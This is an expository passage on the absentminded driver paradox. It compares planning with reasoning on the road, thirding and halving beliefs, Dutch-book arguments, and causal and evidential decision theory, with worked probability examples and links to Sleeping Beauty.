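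Dai objected that the method used by Aumann and colleagues is needlessly indirect. It requires the driver to estimate his location, and it can yield several acceptable continue probabilities or, if he has no coin, none. Dai asked why the driver should not simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection. Following the best plan also gives an answer in cases where action-optimality gives none. A driver without a coin always continues, and one who must choose between two coins uses the coin with the higher expected payoff for the whole drive.

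Some readers thought Dai had misread Aumann and colleagues, who never gave up the best plan and used action-optimality only to describe how the driver can reason if he insists on reasoning at the intersection. Dai replied that approving the plan is not the same as approving of working it out again on the road. The remaining disagreement is narrow and concerns a driver who made no plan or a bad one. In their example with three intersections, Aumann and colleagues would tell a driver who chose p = 1/2 by mistake to keep to it. An updateless driver would instead redo the calculation for the whole drive and exit.

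Dai's advice seems better here. It obviously helps a driver who reasons this way at every intersection, since he exits at the first for a payoff of 7 instead of averaging 6.5. It doesn't hurt even one who has been following p = 1/2 and reconsiders by chance. He visits the three intersections in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1, and their exits pay 7, 0 and 22, so exiting now is worth

(4 · 7 + 2 · 0 + 1 · 22)/7 = 50/7.

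Keeping to p = 1/2 is worth exactly the same.

Dai also acknowledged a weakness in updateless decision theory. It recommends the right action, but he found it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver knows because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. Like Halpern and Pass's theory, it gives the driver no way to answer his passenger.

### What the driver has to remember

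A player who forgets her plan can recover it by working it out again only if there is a single best plan. Halpern and Pass show this by making Example 2 symmetric, so that naming the correct side yields 3 and naming the wrong side yields −6. Stopping still yields 2. The player can now stop if she is on the left and otherwise go on and name right, or do the reverse, and both plans average 2.5. If she goes on and then forgets which plan she was following, she can't recover it by repeating the calculation. Naming a side at random would give her an average of −1.5, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop on both sides and take 2.

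She could avoid this with a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always choosing the plan to play left, as long as she remembers the rule. The driver does not have this problem because he has only one best plan, p = 2/3.

She also has a problem if she remembers too much. *From rules to runs* (2015), following Halpern, points out that a player who changes her plan after seeing the coin, and remembers the change, is imitating a player with perfect recall. Halpern and Moses (2006), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, repeat Halpern's conclusion that an agent may be able to distinguish between "nodes in the same information set".

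Halpern's remedy in 1997 was to describe the game and the player separately. The tree shows what can happen, and a *local state* records what the player has in memory at each moment, including her strategy and any changes to it if she remembers them. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with bridge. The tree should show that a bridge player doesn't know what cards the others hold, because even a player with perfect memory wouldn't know. If she has forgotten the bidding, that belongs in the description of the player.

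In this framework a player chooses an algorithm, and the algorithm determines what she keeps in memory. If using memory lowers her payoff, she may choose to forget. Halpern and Pass think it is especially natural here to judge strategies in advance, since a player has to select her algorithm before it can run. They also suggest that the right notion of equilibrium depends partly on why recall is imperfect. A driver who can store the number 2/3 but not a count of exits can follow his plan, while one who can also store a revised plan may have a different decision problem.

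### Information that arrives after planning

Critics of Dai's proposal argued that a plan made at the start is adequate only because the driver learns nothing on the way. If he receives and acts on information after setting out, they thought, he should analyse his later choices when he makes them. One critic imagined a driver who reaches a junction where a billboard shows the lunch menu at his favourite restaurant. If he likes the menu, he will want to turn right towards the restaurant, and if not, left towards a pizzeria. Both roads then have two identical intersections, and he will not remember which way he turned.

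The reply is that a plan can cover every possible observation. This driver can decide in the bar which way to turn for each menu and what continue probability to use at the intersections. He needs one probability for both roads, because he won't know which road he is on. If he instead waits until he sees the menu, turns right, and picks the best probability for that road, he will have forgotten why he picked it, and possibly what it was, by the time he needs it.

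There is also a general argument that analysis on the road cannot lead to a higher expected payoff than the best advance plan. However the driver decides what to do, his behaviour amounts to a rule that sets the probability of each action after each observation, and he could have adopted that rule in advance.

An example of Dai's shows how such a plan works. Each intersection has a sign that reads "first" or "second", but the signs are unreliable. With probability 0.4 both read "first", with probability 0.4 both read "second", and with probability 0.2 both are correct. The sign at either intersection is therefore right 60% of the time. Let a be the driver's continue probability when he sees "first" and b his continue probability when he sees "second". His expected payoff is

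0.4(4a − 3a²) + 0.4(4b − 3b²) + 0.2(4a − 3ab).

| Rule | Continue after "first" (a) | Continue after "second" (b) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the signs | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ignore the signs | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Best plan | 8/9 | 4/9 | 1.42 |

A driver who obeys the signs does worse than one who ignores them, even though each sign is more likely to be right than wrong. The obedient driver takes the disastrous exit when both signs read "second", which happens 40% of the time. The best plan uses the signs to adjust the driver's probability of exiting but still leaves much to chance.

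The driver cannot list everything he might see on the road. An updateless agent doesn't have to, because when something unexpected happens, it can ask which response it would have chosen in advance for that observation. But it still needs to know how likely the observation was beforehand and what else it might have seen, and an agent that never considered the possibility may have no good estimate of either.

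## What the driver should believe about where he is

A driver who follows the best plan does not need to know which intersection he is at. His passenger may still want to know how likely it is that they have already passed an exit, and a driver who checks his plan on the road usually needs that probability too. Piccione and Rubinstein defined two rules for forming this belief. They used one in their own analysis but had no firm view about which was right.

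### Counting visits and counting drives

*Thirding* gives each location a probability in proportion to how often the driver would visit it if he made the same trip many times with the same plan. His belief in a location is the probability of reaching it, divided by the sum of the probabilities of reaching each location in the information set. This is the rule behind the belief of 3/5 in Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation for p = 2/3. For any continue probability p, it gives the first intersection a probability of

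1/(1 + p).

*Halving* starts from complete histories, which here means whole drives. Each history keeps the probability it had in advance, and the driver divides that probability equally among the visits within it. A drive that ends in the disastrous area has probability 1 − p and includes only the first intersection. Drives that end at home or at the motel have a total probability of p and include both intersections, so each intersection gets half of p. The belief in the first is then

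(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

Each history z has probability P(z) and enters the information set n(z) times. In general, a halver's belief that he is at a given location is the sum of P(z)/n(z) over the histories that pass through that location, divided by the probability of entering the set at least once.

| Continue probability p | Belief in the first intersection, thirding | Belief in the first intersection, halving |
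|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Piccione and Rubinstein called thirding beliefs *consistent* and halving beliefs *Z-consistent*, where Z is their symbol for the set of complete histories. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains the difference by distinguishing the average number of visits to an information set from the probability of reaching it at least once. For the driver, these are 1 + p and 1. The two numbers can differ only if the agent is absentminded, so without absentmindedness thirding and halving give the same beliefs.

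The probabilities that halvers and thirders assign to being at the first intersection never differ by more than 0.09, and neither belief removes the conflict between the driver's plan and his choice on the road. If he has been following p = 2/3 and can reset his probability of continuing for the rest of the drive, he would choose 5/12 as a halver and 1/3 as a thirder. The only strategy he would not want to replace is 1/2 for a halver and 4/9 for a thirder. Halvers also lose the agreement that Aumann and colleagues found between the best plan and the choice of a single turn, because it requires the driver to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection.

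The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers have debated since Adam Elga published it in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Elga asked how strongly she should believe in heads when she is first awakened (quoted in Silvia Milano's paper *Bayesian Beauty*). He answered 1/3, and David Lewis answered 1/2. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection and exits on heads is in much the same position, because he reaches one intersection if the first toss lands heads and two if it lands tails. At an intersection, a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to this drive ending at the first exit, and a halver assigns 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper already contained this structure as Example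 5. The main difference is that the driver's choice affects whether he sees a second intersection, whereas Beauty's decisions do not affect how often she wakes. Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, recast the driver's problem in a framework built for Beauty's and concluded that it supports Elga's answer.

### The forgetful passenger

Thirding has a consequence that at first looks like a mistake, which is that a person's beliefs can change in a way she fully expected. Aumann and colleagues showed this in *The Forgetful Passenger* with someone who has no decisions to make about the route. The car exits at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether she has passed one. Before the trip, she gives the car a probability of 1/4 of passing both. At an intersection, she thinks it twice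 as likely to be the first as the second, so her probability becomes

(2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3.

She was certain all along that she would come to an intersection, and yet her probability has risen.

Aumann and colleagues then offer her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the ticket is worth $25, so she expects to lose $5 by buying it. At an intersection, it is worth $33.33, so she expects to gain $3.33. She therefore refuses the ticket at the start and buys it at the first intersection, although she was certain from the start to reach that intersection.

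This is sensible because she cannot buy at the first intersection without also buying at the second, if the car gets that far. Half the time, the car leaves at the first exit and she loses $30. A quarter of the time, it leaves at the second and she loses $60. In the remaining quarter, she holds two winning tickets and gains $140. Buying at every intersection is thus worth

½(−30) + ¼(−60) + ¼(140) = 5

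dollars per trip, judged before she sets out. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, just as it would at the start, but one bought at the second gains $20, and she buys there on half of her trips. Dividing the $5 by the 1.5 intersections she sees per trip gives the $3.33 again.

This policy breaks even at a ticket price of $33.33, and Aumann and colleagues take this as evidence that her beliefs on the road must be 2/3 and 1/3. A halver who still put the car's probability of passing both exits at 1/4 would refuse every ticket at $30 and miss an average gain of $5 per trip.

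Ordinary forgetting can produce the same effect without absentmindedness. Aumann and colleagues give an example in which a passenger's probability for one destination is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. A trip with three equally likely routes can produce these numbers. One route passes only a red sign, one passes only a blue sign, and one passes both, but by the second sign she has forgotten the first. Whichever colour she sees, two routes remain possible, including the one with both signs.

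Buying a ticket at each intersection is the passenger's best plan, and it is still the best thing to do when she reaches an intersection. But the value of a single ticket is different there, because she no longer knows that the whole road is ahead of her.

### What the drive is worth on the road

The value the driver puts on his trip rises in the same way, from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 on the road if he is a thirder. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, point out that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but on the road he would refuse it.

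Grove and Halpern argue that the expected value of a game from the middle of play is not well defined for an absentminded player unless one adds assumptions. The driver's payoff belongs to a whole drive, and some drives include two intersections, so he has to decide how to count those. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe their approach, they assign probabilities to pairs made up of a destination and an intersection on the way to it, such as ending up at home and being now at the second intersection. They compare two ways of doing this:

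- Each pair gets the probability of its destination divided by the number of intersections on the way. This is halving. The destinations keep their original probabilities of 1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel, so the trip is still worth 4/3.
- Each pair gets the full probability of its destination, and all the numbers are then scaled down so that they add up to 1. This is thirding. Drives with two intersections count twice, which changes the probabilities to 1/5, 4/15 and 8/15 and raises the value to 1.6.

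The drives with two intersections are also the ones that pay something, which is why counting them twice makes the trip look better.

In the 2008 draft, subtitled "no paradox for halfers", Schwarz took the first result as a reason to prefer halving. If the driver's probabilities for the three destinations never change, every probability of continuing has the same value on the road as in the bar, and 2/3 is still the best. Schwarz also gave the usual argument for halving, that the driver has learned nothing about how his coin falls and should therefore keep to its known odds.

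But halving preserves those odds only as long as the driver doesn't know where he is. Suppose he follows p = 2/3 and someone tells him that he is at the first intersection. A halver has given a probability of 1/3 to being there on a drive that ends at the first exit, and another 1/3 to being there on a longer drive. He must now believe that his next toss will come up "exit" with probability 1/2, although the coin does so only one time in three. Schwarz accepts this and builds it into the formulas. It is a high price, since the driver has not tossed the coin yet and knows its bias. If he uses the coin's real odds instead, and keeps the halver's belief of 2/3 in the first intersection, he values the trip at

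(2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)(2) = 14/9,

or about 1.56, and the gap between the bar and the road is back. Halving therefore removes the gap only if he applies it to whole drives, and not just to his location.

Whether the driver should sell the rest of his trip for 4/3 or 1.6 depends on how the offer reaches him, as it did with Halpern and Pass's tap on the shoulder. Suppose a buyer appears rarely and at random, with the same small probability at every intersection. The rest of the drive is worth 4/3 at the first intersection and 2 at the second. Three-fifths of the offers come at the first, so the rest of the drive is worth 1.6 on average when an offer arrives, and he should refuse anything less. If the buyer instead stands at every intersection and offers 1.5, he should accept, because he will then sell at the first intersection and always get 1.5, whereas refusing gets him 4/3 on average.

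### Seeing an exit as news

Everyone so far has assumed that the driver learns nothing when he comes to an intersection. Baratgin and Walliser stated the principle behind this as "no news, no change". Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, hold instead that seeing an exit is informative and that the driver should update on it as he would on any other evidence. They develop this view in two models.

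In one model, the driver is uncertain how absentminded he will be. He may overlook neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he overlooks an exit, he drives past it even if he planned to leave, and he forgets it. He chooses between a plan to continue and a plan to leave:

| Plan | Overlooks neither | Overlooks only the first | Overlooks only the second | Overlooks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
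| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

These four states are mutually exclusive, and the driver's plan doesn't affect which one is true, so they meet the requirements of Savage's decision theory. The two intersections do not meet them, because his choice affects whether he reaches the second, and he can reach both in one drive.

Suppose the driver gives a probability of 0.3 to overlooking only the first exit and 0.2 to overlooking both. In the bar, planning to leave is worth 4(0.3) + 0.2 = 1.4, which is better than the 1 he gets by always continuing. When he sees an exit, he knows that he has not overlooked both, so leaving is now worth 4(0.3)/0.8 = 1.5, which is still better than 1. This evidence can never reverse his preference, because it only rules out the case where he overlooks both exits, and in that case both plans lead to the motel.

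The model describes a different driver from the one in the original story, who notices every intersection but cannot tell which one it is. In the model, he gets home only if he fails to notice the first exit, so his inattention replaces the coin toss. The model also leaves out the plan of continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, which a driver could carry out if he noticed the first exit and remembered it. Milano and Perea acknowledge that their solution relies on reformulating the problem.

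Their other model keeps the original story and adds time. There are two moments, one when the first exit comes up and one when the second would come up. If the driver took the first exit, then at the later moment he is already on his way into the disastrous area. Three destinations and two moments make six possibilities, and Milano and Perea divide the probability of each destination equally between its two moments. The driver then sees an exit. This rules out the possibility that he has already left the highway, and he scales up the other five so that they add up to 1. For p = 2/3, the numbers are as follows, with a halver's beliefs for comparison:

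| Destination and moment | Before he sees an exit | After updating | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motel, at the first exit | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel, at the second exit | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Home, at the first exit | 1/9 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Home, at the second exit | 1/9 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Disastrous area, at the first exit | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Disastrous area, already off the highway | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

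For any p, the possibility he rules out had a probability of (1 − p)/2, which leaves (1 + p)/2. The first moment had a probability of 1/2, so his belief in the first intersection is 1/2 divided by (1 + p)/2, or 1/(1 + p), which is the thirding answer. Piccione and Rubinstein had warned that the formula for thirding resembles Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, only in its notation, because the probabilities in its denominator can add up to more than 1. With the six possibilities, the formula becomes a real application of the rule. Piccione and Rubinstein had already mentioned that one could derive their consistent beliefs from a set of possibilities that includes the time.

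The halver gets his column by moving the excluded 1/6 to the most similar remaining possibility, which is being at the first exit on the same drive. Philosophers call this way of revising beliefs *imaging*. Halving also follows if we assume from the start that a drive into the disastrous area contains only the first moment, because then being at an exit rules nothing out. Thirding and halving differ only in this assumption. Baratgin and Walliser similarly found that Elga's and Lewis's answers differ in a single parameter of Beauty's prior beliefs.

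Milano and Perea defend the equal division by symmetry. If each drive had ten equally probable moments instead of two, updating would still give 1/(1 + p). A more serious worry is that the driver never holds the beliefs in the column headed "Before he sees an exit". He knows when he is in the bar, and presumably also when he is in the disastrous area. He would learn something from seeing an exit only if he had lost track of whether he was on the highway at all, and the story includes no such moment. The six possibilities are better understood as a way to calculate the driver's beliefs than as a description of how they change.

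### From the belief to 0.53

Milano and Perea next ask which p the driver should choose when he sees an exit. They weight each destination by its updated probability, which gives

4 · 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p) + 1 · 2p²/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The slope is zero where 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so the best value is

p = √(7/3) − 1 ≈ 0.53.

At an intersection, this probability seems to give an expected payoff of about 1.67, against 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. It also differs from Piccione and Rubinstein's 4/9, because they held the driver's past behaviour fixed when he considered a new p, while here the new p also changes his beliefs about the past.

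According to Schwarz, the formula had already appeared in the appendix to a 2003 article by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Schwarz calculated the 0.53 in the 2008 draft and treated it as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) examined how thirding and halving combine with causal and evidential decision theory. Thirding with the evidential theory gives 0.53. Milano and Perea say that their derivation of the number does not depend on that theory.

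The numerator 8p − 6p² is twice the payoff that the driver calculates in the bar. If he divided it by a constant, he would get 2/3 again. But he divides it by 1 + p, the average number of intersections on a drive, which favours a lower p. A drive into the disastrous area includes only one intersection, so it counts half as much as a drive that ends at home or at the motel, and he gives too little weight to the risk of leaving at the first exit.

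Rabinowicz, who concluded in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* that the danger to the plan is only apparent, also thinks that the driver's situation has changed once he is on the road. As Milano and Perea summarize the argument, a strategy tells the driver what to do every time he sees an exit. At an intersection, he realizes that he may be at the second one, in which case he can no longer carry out the strategy at both. He is therefore not evaluating the same thing he evaluated in the bar, so it is not surprising that he gets a different number. Milano and Perea think that the change also gives him a reason to depart from his plan.

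A driver who always follows that advice, with p = 0.53, averages about 1.275 per trip, less than the 1.333 he would average with p = 2/3. The supposed gain of 0.07 exists only in an average over intersections, but he receives one payoff per trip.

### What the bets can show

Both sides use bets to test beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein use one to argue against halving in their Example 5, where an agent visits an information set either once or twice, with equal probability. At each visit, the agent can accept a gamble that pays $1.10 if this is the only visit and costs $1 if it is one of two. A halver gives the single visit a probability of 1/2 and accepts, expecting to gain 5 cents. But the losing gamble comes twice, so the agent gets $1.10 half the time and −$2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder gives the single visit a probability of 1/3 and refuses.

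The loss in that example is only an average. Milano and Perea construct bets that lose for certain, which they call a *Dutch strategy*. The driver can bet once in the bar and again at every intersection on whether he will reach a safe place, meaning home or the motel, or end up in the disastrous area. If he follows p = 2/3, a halver gives the safe outcome a probability of 2/3 both in the bar and on the road. Their construction then produces these bets:

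| Bet | Home or motel | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar | +2 | −3.5 |
| At each intersection | −1.25, twice | +3, once |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each bet looks favourable to him when he accepts it, with an expected gain of about 0.17, but he loses 0.5 in total wherever he ends up.

Milano and Perea prove that the driver is safe from all bets of this form if and only if his odds for a safe outcome on the road are exactly twice his odds in the bar. If p is his probability in the bar and q his probability on the road, this means

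q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p), or q = 2p/(1 + p),

which is what their updating gives. One direction of the proof is short. With these odds, a bet that looks favourable on the road also looks favourable in the bar once he counts its safe outcome twice. Adding another bet that looks favourable in the bar keeps the total expectation above zero, so the total cannot be negative at every destination. For any other odds, Milano and Perea show how to construct bets like those in the table.

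This is a good argument for thirding, but it assumes that the driver considers each bet on its own. A halver who asks instead whether to accept such bets at *every* intersection counts the loss twice. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, he calculates ½(1.10) − ½(2) and refuses because the result is negative. In the table, accepting on the road is worth (2/3)(−2.5) + (1/3)(3), which is also negative. The bets therefore work against a halver who decides separately at each visit.

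A careless thirder can also lose if a bet counts only once per drive, however often he accepts it. With a fair coin, he thinks he has a 2/3 chance of getting through, so he may accept a bet that pays 1 if he gets through and loses 1.5 if he doesn't. He gets through on only half the drives, so he loses 0.25 per drive on average. He can avoid this by noticing that accepting a second time changes nothing. A bet's value depends on how often it counts as well as on the driver's belief, and neither rule protects a driver who overlooks this.

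The theorem also doesn't favour driving with p = 0.53, since it holds for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A driver who follows the best plan, p = 2/3, meets its condition if he gives a safe outcome a probability of 2/3 in the bar and 4/5 on the road. Milano and Perea nevertheless write that committing himself to 2/3 would leave him open to a Dutch strategy. Their proof does not support this, as long as he updates his beliefs by their own rule. He is in danger if he expects in the bar to follow 2/3 and then switches to 0.53 on the road. His odds of a safe outcome are then 2 to 1 in the bar and only about 2.2 to 1 at an intersection, where they should be 4 to 1.

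Milano and Perea consider whether the driver should commit himself in advance, and conclude that neither 2/3 nor 0.53 is a rational commitment. He would regret 2/3 on the road and has no reason to choose 0.53 in the bar. They compare him with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens' song to make him irrational. The driver expects his later self to be perfectly rational, so he lacks that reason to bind himself.

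The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*, which tells a person to match her present beliefs to those she expects to hold later. Milano and Perea argue that it does not apply to the driver, so he need not adopt his later self's opinion in advance, even if he trusts that self. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the principle can fail when a person will not know that the later time has come, and the driver at the first intersection does not know that it is the first. Milano and Perea would therefore let him choose 2/3 if he has to decide in the bar, and 0.53 if he can choose on the road.

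The failure of Reflection explains why his beliefs can change predictably without any mistake, but not why he should act on the change by lowering p. Suppose he has committed to 2/3 and someone at each intersection offers to release him for a fee of 0.05. By Milano and Perea's calculation, he gains about 0.07 from being free to use 0.53, so he pays at the first intersection of every drive. He then averages at most 1.225 per trip, compared with 1.333 if he had refused.

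Their argument also depends on different assumptions about what the driver controls when he bets and when he chooses p. They say that when he considers a bet, he should evaluate only accepting it now, because he has no immediate control over his betting at the other time. But they let a new value of p apply at both intersections, and they criticize Aumann and colleagues and Gilboa for holding p fixed at the other intersection. If he held p fixed there, as he does with his betting, his thirding beliefs would give him no reason to depart from 2/3.

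## Whether one choice settles or reveals the other

Aumann and colleagues have the driver hold his choice at the other intersection fixed. *Causal decision theory* does the same, because it judges an act only by what the act causes. *Evidential decision theory* instead judges an act by what you would expect if you learned that you had done it. The driver is the same man with the same information at both intersections, so whatever he decides at one, he very probably decides at the other.

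For a causal reasoner, continuing from the first intersection settles that he will reach the second, but not what he will do there. For an evidential reasoner, the present choice is also evidence of what he does at the other intersection, even if he has already passed it. If he decides by tossing a coin at each intersection, the evidence is his choice of odds, because the tosses are independent and a result of "exit" here gives him no information about the other toss. But if he swaps his coin for one with different odds, he should expect that he uses the new coin at both intersections.

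### Four ways to choose on the road

Either theory can be combined with thirding or halving, so the driver has four ways to choose p at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues' driver is a causal thirder, and p = 2/3 is the only plan he has no reason to depart from. An evidential halver reaches 2/3 more directly. He supposes that any p he picks applies at both intersections, and he gives the three destinations the same probabilities he would have given them in the bar for that p. Each p is therefore worth 4p − 3p² to him, which is highest at p = 2/3.

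The other two combinations disagree with the plan. An evidential thirder also supposes that p applies at both intersections, but his beliefs give extra weight to drives that include two of them, and he settles on 0.53. A causal halver who expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection gives a probability of 1 − q/2 to being at the first and q/2 to being at the second. Exiting is then worth 4 · q/2 = 2q, and continuing is worth

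(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2 = 4 − 4.5q + 1.5q².

He is willing to toss his coin only if the two values are equal, which means 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.74.

| Reasoning at the intersection | Continue probability p | Expected payoff judged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal with thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Evidential with halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Causal with halving | 0.74 | 1.316 |
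| Evidential with thirding | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Thirding beliefs held fixed, every later choice changed | 4/9 | 1.185 |

On a drive with two intersections, the driver applies his rule twice, and his reasoning must account for this exactly once. A thirder accounts for it in his beliefs, by giving such drives double weight. An evidential reasoner accounts for it by supposing, when he works out a choice's effects, that he makes the choice twice. The evidential thirder does both, so he gives the longer drives too much weight. The causal halver does neither, so he gives too little weight to already being at the second intersection and continues too often.

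The last row shows Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule, under which a new p also governs the later turn. This rule makes sense for a causal reasoner only if his decision at the first intersection binds him at the second.

### Choosing without a coin

In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz also analysed a driver who can't randomize. A causal reasoner then has three possibilities to consider, because the value of continuing from the first intersection depends on what he would do at the second:

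| Present choice | At the first, would continue at the second | At the first, would exit at the second | At the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The more confident the driver is that he takes one option at intersections, whether continuing or exiting, the better the other looks. Schwarz found that exiting becomes the better choice once the driver's confidence that he continues passes a cut-off of either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether he is certain that he acts the same way at both intersections.

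Suppose first that he treats the two acts as independent and assigns probability x to continuing at each intersection. As a thirder, he weights the three possibilities in the proportions x : 1 − x : x. Continuing is better when x + 4(1 − x) + x > 4x, that is, when x < 2/3.

Now suppose he is certain the two acts match. If he is someone who continues, he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so the first and third possibilities each have probability x/2. If he is someone who exits, he must be at the first, so the second possibility has probability 1 − x. Continuing is then better if 4 − 3x is more than 2x, that is, if x is below 4/5. Here x is his confidence, once on the road, that he is someone who continues. A thirder who was 2/3 sure of this in the bar becomes 4/5 sure when he reaches an intersection, so the two cut-offs are closer than they look.

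Under either assumption, a causal reasoner may end up undecided. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps shifting confidence towards whichever act currently looks better. In the driver's case, this process can stop at the cut-off, where continuing and exiting are both worth 1.6. An evidential reasoner continues, which is also the best plan for a driver with no coin. If he exits, he concludes that he exits at every intersection and is therefore at the first, for a payoff of 0. If he continues, he concludes that he will end up at the motel, for a payoff of 1.

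### Matching beliefs to the decision theory

The table of four combinations suggests that neither thirding nor halving is by itself right or wrong for decisions. Briggs (2009) defends this view for Sleeping Beauty and similar cases in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, and develops it in an article published the next year. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halvers. One argument uses scoring rules, which measure how far beliefs are from the truth. The other uses *Dutch books*, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

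Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why the two pairs bet alike. Let P be the prior probability of a complete history, N the number of visits in it, and X what a bet pays in that history each time the agent accepts it. The agent considers the same bet at every visit. Each kind of reasoner accepts if the following sum over all histories is positive:

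- Causal halver: Σ P · X
- Causal thirder: Σ (P · N) · X
- Evidential halver: Σ P · (N · X)
- Evidential thirder: Σ (P · N) · (N · X)

The average gain from accepting at every visit is Σ P · N · X, so the causal thirder and the evidential halver both calculate it correctly. Briggs proved that agents who bet this way are safe from a sure loss, so an evidential halver refuses the bets that would cost the driver 0.5 wherever he ended up.

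Two small games show the errors of the other two pairs. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015), Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. If the coin landed tails, she wakes twice, and choosing Right pays 2 each time. If it landed heads, she wakes once, and choosing Left pays 3 in one game and 5 in the other.

| Reasoning on waking | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 |
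|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Right (2 against 1.5) | Left (2.5 against 2) |
| Causal with thirding | Right | Left |
| Evidential with halving | Right | Left |
| Causal with halving | Left | Left |
| Evidential with thirding | Right | Right |

The causal halver gives the tails wakings too little weight in the first game, and the evidential thirder gives them too much in the second.

Conitzer proves that a causal thirder does as well as the best plan in what he calls *additive* games. In these games, Beauty's acts do not affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she wakes, and her total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs, one for each waking. The driver's problem is not additive, because his choice at the first intersection determines whether he reaches the second. Conitzer's theorem therefore does not cover it, and the agreement between causal thirding and the driver's best plan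 rests on Piccione and Rubinstein's result about action-optimality.

Evidential reasoning protects only some halvers. Suppose the driver follows p = 2/3, and someone tells him that he is at the first intersection. A halver who then raises his probability of ending up in the disastrous area from 1/3 to 1/2 can still lose for certain. In the bar, he would accept a bet that pays 1 if he reaches home or the motel and loses 1.8 if he doesn't. At the first intersection, he would accept one that pays 1.6 if he ends up in the disastrous area and loses 1.4 if he doesn't. Together, the bets lose him 0.2 if he takes the first exit and 0.4 if he drives past it. Each bet is offered only once, so counting repeated visits doesn't help him.

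Kai Draper and Joel Pust used bets of this form against some halvers in Beauty's case. The bets fail against a *double halver*, who keeps the original probability even after learning which visit this is. Every drive passes the first intersection, so a driver who learns he is there can't rule out any drive. If he is a double halver, he still gives the disastrous area a probability of 1/3. Briggs recommends this kind of halving.

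### When the two visits look different

Briggs's proof assumes that the agent has exactly the same information at every visit. Real intersections differ in small ways, and even irrelevant differences affect a halver's beliefs. Suppose the driver sees a passing car at each intersection, with a random number plate that is almost certainly different each time. A drive with two intersections is about twice as likely to include any particular plate as a drive with one. A halver who keeps the original odds among all the histories that fit what he has seen must then give the longer drives about double the weight, which gives him a thirder's beliefs.

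If he also takes his choice as evidence about the other visit, he will now choose p = 0.53. His expected payoff has fallen from 1.333 to 1.275 because he noticed a car. A causal thirder's beliefs and choice stay the same. Briggs counts this stability in favour of thirding. (One sentence of the thesis draws the conclusion that it favours evidential theory, apparently by mistake, since Briggs pairs thirding with causal theory.)

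Some halvers reject this way of updating. John Pittard objected to it, and Conitzer describes an alternative in which the agent treats the present visit as a random draw from all the visits in the actual history, so the number plate makes no difference. Conitzer's bets are designed to make evidential reasoners lose money whichever rule they use for their beliefs.

In this example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes in a white room, three cases are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halvers and thirders agree on these probabilities, because every possible history includes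 two wakings and none includes two in a white room.

A bookmaker offers her one bet beforehand and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

| Bet | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| At each waking in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Beauty gains 1 on average from the first bet, so she accepts it. In a white room, a causal reasoner values the second bet at (2/3)(9) − (1/3)(24) = −2 and refuses it. An evidential reasoner thinks accepting here shows that she also accepts in the black room, so she values it at (2/3)(18) − (1/3)(24) = 4. The evidential reasoner therefore accepts in both rooms and loses 2 in total whatever happens.

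She mistakenly counts the gains from her black-room choice without all of its losses. Accepting in a black room loses money only when Monday is black and Tuesday is grey, and she can rule that history out because she is in a white room. An updateless agent would avoid this mistake by working out, before seeing either colour, that a rule of accepting in both rooms loses 3 on average.

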